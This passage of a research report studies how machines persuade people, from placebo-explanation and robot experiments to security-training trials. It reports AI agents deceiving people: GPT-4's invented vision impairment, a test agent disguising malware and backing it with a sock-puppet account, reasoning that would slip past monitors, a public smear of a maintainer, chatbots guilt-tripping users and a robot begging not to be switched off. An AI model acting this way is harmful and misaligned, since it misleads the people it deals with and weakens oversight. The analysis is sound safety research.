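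The experiments from before 2025 are partly out of date. Most used scripted software or robots with a hidden operator, and few participants had ever talked with a machine that could answer sensibly.

### Placebic explanations from software

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted the copier experiment to a phone app that recommended meals. Thirty Germans with a background in IT used the app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app always recommended salad for lunch.

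One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third group learned how the app used the details to calculate calories and nutritional values, and how certain its recommendations were.

| | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
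| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Even with ten people per group, chance is unlikely to explain the gap in trust between the first two groups (Fisher's exact test, *p* of about 0.005). The gap in how many people chose the salad is less certain (*p* of about 0.09). A bigger problem is that the placebic explanation for the meals wasn't quite empty. It included a promise of "the best result" from the recommended meal, and all four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The app also asked for personal details and gave an empty reason, which is closer to the requests in this report. But participants had to enter the details to finish the task, so we can't tell whether the reason increased compliance.

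Later experiments with poor explanations had different results. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated the accuracy of image-recognition software when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people judged whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer followed the AI's suggestions when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. These explanations had content that people could dispute, though, while "because the algorithm takes them into account" has very little.

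*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews the most relevant comparisons, which come from experiments with placebic (empty) explanations. In one, these explanations made people more trusting and less uncertain when they thought a person had given them, but not when they thought a machine had. In another, they made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. In a third, however, they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, compared with no explanation. Empty explanations therefore seem to have less effect on people who know the source is a machine, but they can still influence them.

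In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged how large the error in a prediction was. Those who saw a language model's explanation of that prediction were right 48% of the time, compared with 46% for those who saw an explanation the model had written for a different prediction and 45% for those who saw none. Both kinds of explanation made people slightly more confident, although the evidence for the mismatched kind is borderline (*p* = 0.051).

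### A robot at the door

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) tested a request that carried a risk, whereas the earlier participants had risked nothing by trusting the software. On several evenings in March 2016, they placed a small wheeled robot at the locked entrances of two Harvard student residences. When somebody approached, it said, "Hello! Would you let me in?" Signs at the doors discouraged people from letting others in, and less than a week earlier all students had received an email about thieves who got in this way.

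In another version, the robot carried a box of cookies and the logo of an invented delivery company. It added, "I am making a delivery." The team also placed the plain robot inside and had it ask to be let out.

| Request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To come in, no purpose given | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To come in, making a delivery | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
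| To go out, no purpose given | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |

Among people who were alone, the delivery story raised compliance by 57 percentage points, plus or minus 27 (two standard errors). Many who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it wanted, and nobody said this about the delivery robot. The visible cookies and logo also supported the story, so the words account for only part of the increase.

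Most groups let the robot in whether or not it gave a purpose. Booth and colleagues suggest that people felt reassured by company and kept their doubts to themselves. When one person in a group asked the robot whether it had an access card, it just repeated its request, and the group let it in. This is only one case, but it resembles the beggar experiment, in which an answer with almost no content was usually enough.

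In 15 of the 72 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. People helped at a lower rate in the other trials (29 of 57), but the difference could be chance. According to the paper's description of its methods, interviewers asked about concerns only when someone had helped, which would by itself produce more mentions of bombs among helpers. Still, the 13 cases show that a person can think of a serious danger and open the door anyway.

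Everyone could see that the robot was a machine, but some people thought a person was making the request. In the interviews, 38 people correctly thought somebody was controlling it remotely, and 49 thought it was acting by itself. Booth and colleagues found no clear link between this belief and helping. The robot was a novelty in 2016, and one woman said she let it in only to share the video. Delivery robots are now common on some campuses, which probably makes the story more believable and the robot less amusing.

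### Machines that ask for sympathy

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested whether a robot can persuade people by saying it is afraid, which is a stranger reason for a machine to give than having a delivery to make. Eighty-five people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of them, the robot begged them not to and said it was scared that "it will not brighten up again".

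When a robot pleaded not to be switched off, 13 of 43 people left it on, compared with 1 of 42 when it stayed silent. The difference is 28 percentage points, plus or minus 15. Those who switched it off took 10.0 seconds on average after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one. Of the 14 who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they didn't want to act against its will.

The participants thought they were testing a new algorithm, so they probably believed the plea came from the machine itself. In fact, an experimenter in another room was choosing scripted lines. The experiment compared a frightened plea with silence, and a calm request to stay on might have worked as well. Participants also lost nothing by leaving the robot on, and 70% of those who heard the plea still switched it off.

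After the robot's plea, people hesitated longer if it had been businesslike beforehand (14.4 seconds) than if it had been chatty and personal (6.2 seconds). Horstmann and colleagues had expected the reverse, and the reason may be that an emotional outburst from a businesslike machine was a surprise. People with strongly negative attitudes to robots, the closest in this experiment to wary recipients, hesitated no longer after a plea than without one. However, the analysis leaves out anyone who let the robot stay on.

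Commercial chatbots now make similar pleas without a hidden operator. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied six apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. In each app, they had a language model play the user in 200 short conversations and ended each one with a goodbye. Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure at rates from 14% to 59%, with an average of 37%. The sixth, a wellness app, never did. About a fifth of the pressuring replies suggested that leaving would hurt the chatbot.

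In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes with a chatbot that they knew was an AI companion. Each person then sent a goodbye and got one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and one of these replies, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
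|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Pretends to hold the user back by the arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |

The appeal to need had the weakest effect on how long people stayed (*d* = 0.38), and the appeal to curiosity had the strongest (*d* = 1.02). Reported guilt did not explain the effect of any reply. Some of each increase may have nothing to do with emotion, because the neutral farewell closed the conversation while the other replies gave people something to answer.

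People who stayed a little longer did not necessarily do what the chatbot asked. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied, and in about three-quarters the person said again that they were leaving. Of those who replied to the needy plea, 54% were polite, 21% pushed back, and only 2% seemed curious. People stayed an average of 26 seconds longer after being asked in this way not to leave, and they probably spent much of that time on a courteous second goodbye. Their courtesy is still notable because they knew they were talking to software.

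The needy plea caused a large backlash. It made people more likely to stop using the app, and raised their intention to criticise it to others from 35 to 62 and their belief that the company deserved to be sued from 17 to 31. The hint of one more thing to tell caused no measurable backlash, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. These participants had read only one exchange from an invented app, and somebody who has talked to the same companion every day for a year might feel more guilt and less annoyance.

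### Reasons and advice from language models

A language model can also give reasons unrelated to its own feelings. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) showed 320 people predictions labelled as coming from AI. The predictions were about whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and about 70% were right. Participants saw the prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, then made their own choice and learned the correct answer.

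People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none (*p* = 0.03). Persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. Extreme explanations, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, produced no reliable increase and made people slower to decide. None of the explanations made people more accurate, and much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions.

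These explanations at least supported the model's actual predictions. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) examines false reasons and reports the more worrying result stated in its title.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions on subjects such as physics and probability to test whether people learn to discount a machine that keeps misleading them. In their third experiment, 420 students got advice from GPT-4.5 on five questions. On the first four, the advice was always right or always wrong, and only some students learned the correct answers. On the fifth, which the student had already answered correctly with 95% confidence on average, the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share who switched to it.

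| Earlier advice | After a conversation | After a one-line hint |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, and students learned the answers | 67% | 25% |
| Always wrong, and students learned the answers | 21% | 6% |
| Always right, but students never learned the answers | 38% | 19% |
| Always wrong, but students never learned the answers | 48% | 16% |

Students became more cautious when they could see that the advice had been wrong. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce their reliance on the model. In these experiments, reliance started high and mostly fell only when people saw errors. Levine's truth default would lead us to expect this pattern between people, and here it also appears with a machine.

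The gap between the table's columns mixes the effect of reasons with the effect of knowing the source. The hint named an answer without giving any reason, and only the students who got hints learned that the advice came from AI. The instructions for the conversations mentioned "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

The fourth experiment shows more clearly what people suspected. It compared GPT-5 with human advisers, again without telling people which they were talking to. Afterwards, 94% of those who had talked with GPT-5 thought their adviser was an AI, as did 53% of those who had talked with a person. GPT-5 still got people to agree 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human advisers. People may have realised they were talking to an AI only late in the conversation, or only when asked in the survey. But the result is consistent with the phone experiment, in which many people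 gave confidential information to callers they later said they had recognised as AI.

Repeated errors made the model look both more dishonest and more mistaken, to about the same degree. In the first experiment, people who had watched it fail four times rated the likelihood of deliberate deception at 5.9 out of 7 and of honest error at 5.7. Those who had seen it be right all four times gave ratings of 4.2 and 4.3. People noticed that something was wrong but couldn't tell whether the model was deceiving them or mistaken, though the researchers had told it to mislead them. Someone who knows that AI makes mistakes may excuse a false reason from it that they would hold against a person.

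Taking advice differs from doing a favour because people who follow advice expect to benefit themselves. These experiments show that a machine can make a claim believable even when people know or suspect it is a machine, and a false reason works only if people believe it. They don't show that people will then give the machine something.

### How well each kind of reason holds up

Placebic reasons seem to lose the most when people know that the source is a machine. They are the only kind for which experiments have compared the same sort of reason from a person and from a machine, and in two such comparisons the reason helped only when it came from a person. Reeves and Nass's theory would not predict this. The results from the meal app and the AI classifier suggest that placebic reasons from a machine may still have some effect.

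Substantive reasons persuade most reliably when people know a machine is asking. People who were alone let the robot in four times as often when it stated a purpose, and a plain explanation led people to follow an AI that was labelled as one on screen. Both worked without emotional pressure, and Marusich and colleagues found that stronger persuasion had no further effect.

Appeals to sympathy fall somewhere in between. They persuaded a minority of people when helping required no sacrifice. Companion chatbots that used them kept users a few seconds longer but lost much of their goodwill. None of these experiments had a person make the same plea, so we can't tell how much less persuasive it was coming from a machine.

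But all these pleas concerned the machine's own feelings. An AI agent can disclose that it is an AI and still ask for help on behalf of a sick client. The recipient then has to decide whether the client exists rather than whether software can suffer, and knowing that a machine wrote the message doesn't settle that. The delivery robot came closest, since its story implied that somebody inside was waiting for cookies. A direct test would be to send the same request for a client in need from a human assistant and from a declared AI assistant, and compare how many people comply.

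## What AI agents have told real people, and what happened

In the experiments so far, researchers decided what the machine would ask for and usually which reason it would give. AI agents have also made requests of real people while working on other tasks, and came up with their own reasons and wording. The people in these cases often had something to lose. But each case happened only once, with no comparison group that heard a different reason, so it is usually impossible to tell how much the reason affected the outcome.

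### A vision impairment and two puzzles

In the best-known case, made public in 2023, ARC Evals told GPT-4 to hire someone to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The researchers gave the model a false name and an account on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs. GPT-4 offered $20, and the worker opened the account.

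GPT-4 then had to solve a CAPTCHA to log in. It planned to pass the puzzle to another copy of itself, which couldn't see the picture either. A researcher replaced that step with a sentence saying the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then apologised to the worker for asking one more thing, said it needed the answer to log in, and got it.

The website responded with a second puzzle. Before GPT-4 could send it, the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether the client was a robot that couldn't solve it. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It claimed to have a vision impairment and sent the second puzzle at once. The worker answered at 8:14 without mentioning the excuse.

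The model came up with the lie itself, but the scheme was partly the researchers' work. A researcher wrote that one step of reasoning, operated the browser, described each page to the model in text and was lenient when its commands were unclear. The case therefore shows that GPT-4 could invent a fitting excuse when somebody questioned it, but not that it could have hired and deceived the worker unaided.

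It also can't show that the excuse caused the worker to comply. The worker had already done the job and solved one puzzle, and was still waiting for a good review they had requested from the client. They solved the second puzzle about five minutes after asking if the client was a robot, no longer than the first had taken. Perhaps the question was mostly a joke, and the worker would have continued whatever the client said, even an honest "yes".

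We can learn little from one such case about whether the vision excuse works. Suppose 90% of workers in that position would have solved the second puzzle regardless of the reply. Even if the excuse worked every time, compliance would be only 1.1 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.9) as it would be if the excuse made no difference. If only half would have continued anyway, the ratio would be 2, which is still weak evidence. Sympathy research gives some reason to expect a claim of poor eyesight to help, but the transcript adds almost no evidence.

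The agent didn't succeed either. It gave the worker five stars and a 10% tip before submitting the second answer, and by then the puzzle had timed out. The researcher stopped there to avoid bothering the worker further.

### A maintainer who gave in

In spring 2026, a maintainer of Anaconda, the program that installs the Fedora version of the Linux operating system, received a series of answers, rather than the single one the TaskRabbit worker received. The maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes enter the software, had objected to a proposed fix that was incorrect.

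*AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), a report from the Linux news site LWN, describes how the episode came to light. On 27 May, Adam Williamson, who works on testing Fedora, wrote to the contributor whose account had proposed the fix, and copied in two of the project's mailing lists. The account seemed to be controlled by an unsupervised AI agent. Williamson had found dozens of cases where it had assigned itself bug reports or closed them too early. Some of its comments only repeated the original report, and Williamson called another "superficially plausible, but problematic in other ways".

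The agent had answered objections to its fix with generated justifications that, in Williamson's words, "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix" (adding it to the project's code). "Overwhelmed" is Williamson's judgement, and the maintainer may have seen it differently. One of the justifications may have seemed convincing, or the maintainer may have decided that a small change wasn't worth more argument. A better argument would help an agent in the first case, and more arguments would help it in the second.

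Repetition can succeed even if each argument is weak. Suppose a careful reviewer has a 10% chance of accepting any one wrong justification. If the chances are independent, the probability of accepting at least one of *n* such justifications is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% after five and 65% after ten. In practice they aren't independent, because a reviewer who has caught four errors should trust the fifth message less, but a tired reviewer may check it less carefully. A reviewer may need 15 minutes to check a justification that the agent wrote in seconds.

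The justifications may have been sincere mistakes rather than pretexts. A language model can defend a wrong fix because it has misunderstood the problem, and Williamson accused nobody of sabotage. The distinction made little difference to the maintainer, because an honest mistake in an installer can do as much damage as sabotage and takes as long to find.

Developers later reversed the change. Fedora also removed the account's group privileges, according to LWN, which calls the agent only "allegedly rogue". It is still uncertain who was running the agent. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports that the account's holder told Williamson that somebody had compromised his credentials and that he was not involved. It's FOSS accepts this and describes the account as hijacked. If that is right, the agent's operator and purpose are unknown. A thief might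 have wanted to build a record of accepted fixes, while a careless owner would probably just have wanted bugs closed.

The answer also affects what we can learn from the case about persuasion. Unlike a stranger's account, which has no past for a wary person to examine, a stolen account comes with its owner's real history. Fedora developers who looked up the contributor would have found a real person, and might have trusted the agent's explanations more as a result.

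### Malicious code and a false witness

Two months later, an agent lied to a person who had correctly accused it of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well agents could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some of the agents acted against real people and organisations instead.

AISI ran its two challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs it found 19 actions that went beyond the test.

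| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not 19 separate attempts to deceive someone. Some, such as leaving messages for other agents, involved no persuasion.

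AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that the developers use to block cyberattacks. Nobody monitored the runs in real time, and the instructions neither forbade nor suggested deceiving people. In some runs, AISI had mistakenly given instructions that made the task seem impossible within the rules, which may have pushed the agents to try other routes. But an agent also went out of bounds in runs where the instructions were adequate. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

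In the most serious run, the agent wrongly concluded that a small open-source project called myNetwork was connected to its target. It proposed a change containing malicious code to the project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. The agent first presented the change as an ordinary crash fix and said that it had checked the work and thought it was ready.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* draws on a Reuters interview with Sinan Can Demir, the 24-year-old University of Texas at Dallas student who noticed the attack. Demir publicly warned the project's maintainer not to accept the agent's code change because it contained malware. The agent edited the code to look harmless and argued with Demir in the discussion below it. It claimed that it had accidentally left the malicious part in from private testing, and kept urging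 the maintainer to merge the change.

Leaving test code in a finished change is usually a mediocre excuse, because it admits to carelessness that could have been avoided. But Demir had accused the agent of malice, and carelessness is easy to forgive by comparison. The excuse also explained the evidence instead of disputing it, and nobody else could check what had happened in private testing. Once the agent had edited the code, a reader who arrived late would have found little to object to.

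The agent also challenged its critic, saying, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report in which the agent writes that nothing in its change downloads or runs anything. That may have been true of the edited version, but it would still have misled anyone who wanted to know whether Demir's warning had been right.

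The agent then posted from a second account it had created, posing as a myNetwork user who had personally reviewed the change and found no malware. The summary of its reasoning in the diagram shows that it planned to post this endorsement a few minutes after its reply from the first account, so that the two would look independent. It then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

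Demir told Reuters that he did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent and that he began to doubt his conclusion after reading the replies from both accounts. His doubt was reasonable if the second account belonged to somebody else. Suppose he was initially 95% sure that the code was malicious, which is odds of 19 to 1, and that a genuine reviewer would call clean code clean 95% of the time and well-hidden malware clean 20% of the time. A clean verdict is then 4.75 times as likely for clean code as for malware, so it should reduce his odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second genuine reviewer who agreed would lower his confidence to 46%.

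A sock puppet gives the same verdict whether or not the code is clean, so its verdict should leave the odds at 19 to 1. Demir couldn't tell from the discussion whether a reviewer was a sock puppet. More replies would not have helped, since the agent could have supplied any number of reviewers.

To check, he ran the code in an isolated environment, where it could not harm his system, and used Claude to help examine it. The code was malicious, as he had first thought. The maintainer confirmed this and closed the request for security reasons.

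Demir was right to be wary, yet he nearly lost confidence in his suspicion. This fits Levine's finding that suspicious people still give some credit to what they hear, but not the cheap-talk prediction that a wary person should give no weight to statements anyone could make. However, Demir did not have to decide whether to merge the change. We don't know how far the maintainer believed the agent at any point, so the case can't show how close the agent came to succeeding.

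The same agent emailed the maintainer and another developer under invented identities, but none of the emails worked. When GitHub suspended one of the agent's accounts, the agent appealed. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but it judged that several attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on people being vigilant.

### Whether the agent thought the people were real

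During the test, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was deceiving as "personas". It may have thought they were characters in an exercise, in which case its false statements would be more like moves in a game than lies. That would not have helped Demir, but if the agent deceived people only because it thought they were fictional, good evidence that they were real should stop it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in October (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Agents on long tasks regularly replace the record of their work with a summary. The team took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue on a simulated internet, where it couldn't harm anyone. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer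 and the limits of the task.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it went back to the task, it attacked anyway in every run the team observed, even with 16 additions. It mostly stopped only when the team also inserted a section telling it not to attack, and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

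Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

The models also gave themselves poor reasons. For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is not evidence either way. The team listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the agent to carry on.

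Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. It is a problem for anyone who supervises an agent by reading its reasoning, because the agent's reasons could persuade the supervisor too. Anthropic noted this problem after a separate incident of its own. Its monitoring software would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's mistaken reasoning seemed to justify it. In many of AISI's simulated runs, the models did not consider harm at all. Depending on the model, they mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked.

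Results for newer models are mixed. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. Constantin reports that Anthropic's newer models began the same attack far less often in replays. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that the improvement in one of them, Opus 5.5, may partly reflect its awareness that it might be in a test. AISI had announced in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The people in these replays were simulated, so the results measure how readily agents deceive but not how often real people would believe them.

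### Requests from an AI village and an invented reporter

People dismiss most unsolicited requests before considering the reasons given. AI Village is a project in which several AI agents, each with a computer, share a group chat and work on goals such as raising money for charity. A non-profit called Sage runs it, according to Willison. In 2025 the agents had the goal of reducing global poverty as much as they could. One of them, Claude Opus 4.1, built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it.

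The agents gave helping people in poverty as the reason to use the tool, appealing to the needs of others and not their own. The emails also included false claims. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the project's account of the episode, explains that the agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anybody.

The one charity that answered, Heifer International, sent separate refusals to two of the agents, from different members of staff. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* quotes the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took the polite refusal to mean that "they read and reviewed our tool". An agent that records a refusal as a review could tell the next charity that others have reviewed the tool. That charity would then have a false reason to trust the tool, even though the agent had no plan to deceive.

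Nobody asked the charities what they thought of the emails. They may have suspected that an AI wrote them, disbelieved the claims or had no use for the tool, and those that didn't reply may never have opened the message. There were also too few emails to show that such appeals fail. If 30 emails had reached charities and none had agreed, the true rate of agreement could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of attempts.

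Even a message that asks for nothing can offend the recipient. Willison describes how an AI Village agent emailed the programmer Rob Pike to thank him for his contributions to computing. The email was openly credited to an AI, and Pike was furious. The project has since told its agents not to send unsolicited emails.

Tom's Hardware reports that a news site, Acutus, sent a press inquiry under the false identity of a reporter called Michael Chen. The recipient searched for Chen and found no record of anyone by that name at the site. An investigation prompted by the inquiry found that the site's code included a system for contacting people and interviewing them with automated written questions.

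Journalists rarely need to justify a request for comment, since people generally understand why a reporter wants one. Looking up the name was enough to expose the false identity, so the recipient did not have to judge whether the wording sounded human. Detection software later identified the email as AI-generated. The people who set up the system probably chose the false identity, so this is more a case of people deceiving through software than of an agent deciding to lie.

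### Public pressure in place of a reason

An agent that fails to persuade someone can try to make refusal unpleasant. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, declined it because the project wants every contribution to have a person behind it who understands the change.

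The agent published a blog post that named Shambaugh, accused him of prejudice against AI and speculated that he felt threatened. The agent did not offer a better reason for accepting its code. The project still did not accept the change, and the agent later posted an apology.

Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an AI, and testing its code would not have helped him because he was not objecting to faults in it. The attack could harm him whether or not he believed it, since other people might read the post, as might software that gathers information about him. The target of such pressure has to judge whether giving in would be worse than the criticism. A maintainer who can point to a rule the project had already adopted is in a stronger position than one who has to defend a personal decision.

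The Fedora case may have involved some of the same pressure, applied more politely. A maintainer can end the discussion by agreeing, and every other way of ending it becomes more tiring when the agent keeps offering justifications.

### Deceptions that nobody noticed

These cases are a poor sample of what AI agents have told people, because someone who believes a lie has no reason to complain. Demir's case became known because he recognised the malware and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers. If the agent had used an ordinary connection and somebody had believed it, there might have been neither warning.

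Apparent success rates can be far too low when people discover failures more often than successes. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts to deceive people and half of them work. If people discover 20% of the failures but only 2% of the successes, the public will hear of 100 failures and 10 successes. Agents will seem to succeed about 9% of the time when the true figure is 50%.

Even organisations that keep complete records can overlook incidents. In July 2026, after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. When Anthropic examined those in August, it found a fourth case, from January. These were break-ins, not attempts to persuade anyone, but a polite message containing a lie is probably harder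 to find in a transcript.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had also scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past tests, with almost four million messages, for similar behaviour. Such records are the best remedy for the problem because they include attempts whatever their result. Outside laboratories, usually only the operator has them, and in the Fedora case nobody knows for certain who the operator was.

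Thousands of failed requests may also never become known cases, because people delete most unwanted messages without telling anyone. Journalists prefer striking successes, and the TaskRabbit story spread because the lie seemed to work. The known cases may therefore exaggerate how persuasive agents are when they send short requests to strangers, though they more likely understate how persuasive agents are in careful deceptions that leave no visible damage.

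The table sets out the known cases in rough order of date, with the undated press inquiry last.

| Case | Request | Reason or pressure | What the recipient suspected | Outcome | What seems to have decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskRabbit (2023) | Solve a second CAPTCHA | The client has a vision impairment | That the client might be a robot, perhaps as a joke | The worker solved it, but it timed out | Unclear; the worker had already solved one without the excuse |
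| AI Village (2025) | Use a tool for checking benefits | It would help people in poverty | Unknown | One charity replied and declined twice | Unknown; most of the addresses did not exist |
| Matplotlib (February 2026) | Accept a speed improvement | A public attack on the maintainer | Knew that it was an AI | Refused | The project's policy on human responsibility |
| Fedora (spring 2026) | Merge an incorrect fix | Repeated technical justifications | That the fix was wrong | Merged, then reversed | Probably the number of replies; later, a review of the account's history |
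| AISI test (July 2026) | Merge a change with malicious code | A crash fix; then code left over from private testing, with a sock puppet's support | That the code was malware | Refused | Demir's test of the code in isolation, and the maintainer's review |
| Acutus (undated) | Answer a press inquiry | The sender is a reporter | That the reporter might not exist | Led to an investigation of the site | A search for the reporter's name |

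## Trials of training, warnings and disclosure

Demir became suspicious of the agent's code without having been warned. Many organisations try to make their staff as alert through training, and some laws require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. Both safeguards leave the decision to the recipient, so they help only if the recipient decides better as a result.

### Leaflets about office keys and telephone scams

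In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2015) sent 31 people to the offices of 118 university employees to ask for their keys. Of the 54 employees randomly chosen to receive information about social engineering beforehand, 20 (37.0%) handed over their keys, compared with 40 of the other 64 (62.5%). The difference is about 25 percentage points, plus or minus 18 (two standard errors). Half of the visitors also invoked authority, which had no significant effect.

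The team then looked at how long the effects of such training last. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had four students phone 48 researchers at the University of Twente. The callers claimed the researcher's computer was sending spam and asked the researcher to download and run a program. One or two weeks before the calls, some departments had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder printed with "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents."

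| Training | Ran the program |
|---|---|
| None, or none that the person remembered | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| One week before the call | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Two weeks before the call | 6 of 11 (55%) |

The training seems to have worked for a week and then stopped, but the groups are too small to be sure. Fisher's exact test gives a *p* of about 0.06 when the one-week group is compared with either of the others. The true rate after two weeks could be from 25% to 85%, so some benefit may have remained.

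Bullée and colleagues also sorted people by whether they remembered the material, which could make the training look more effective than it was if people who remember leaflets are more careful anyway. But this makes the two-week result more striking, because all six people in that group who ran the program remembered the warning. It either didn't come to mind when the phone rang or didn't seem to apply. Across the two informed groups, 32% of people ran the program, compared with 46% of the others. Bullée's later summary for the British research centre CREST, *Psychological manipulation*, gives a larger gap, with 17% of informed people and 40% of the others installing the software.

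### A warning that shoppers ignored

A warning can fail even when it comes just before a request and has no time to fade. Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017), in *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*, asked visitors to a Dutch shopping district for personal details. Some people first answered questions meant to remind them of online crime, and some got a warning not to disclose personal information. Neither made a significant difference, and there were signs that the warning increased disclosure. Overall, 79.1% gave their email address and 43.5% gave nine of the 18 digits of their bank account number.

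Junger and colleagues conclude that people need to learn which information is sensitive. Someone who sees no harm in sharing half an account number can agree with the warning and still write the digits down. The phone experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues supports this explanation, since fewer people gave AI callers confidential information when the warning included examples of such information.

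A warning's effect also depends on its form. *Active* warnings make people respond before they can continue, while *passive* ones only display a message. *I Didn't Want That!* reports a large experiment on misleading offers shown after an online purchase. Active warnings significantly changed how many people accepted the offers, but passive ones did no better than no warning.

### Eight months of phishing training at a hospital

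*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025) is the strongest test of workplace training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails sent in 2023 to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to a control group or to one of four kinds of training. Employees in the training groups who clicked a link saw a web page about phishing, while those in the control group saw an error message.

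The training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% range 5% to 14%), so the benefit was probably real but small. The choice of email mattered much more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked in an email about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked in one about a change to the vacation policy. Training hardly reduced clicks for the vacation email (from 31.0% to about 30.8%), but it cut clicks for an email about a login problem from 3.4% to about 1.1%.

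All employees also had to take an annual online security course. Those who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

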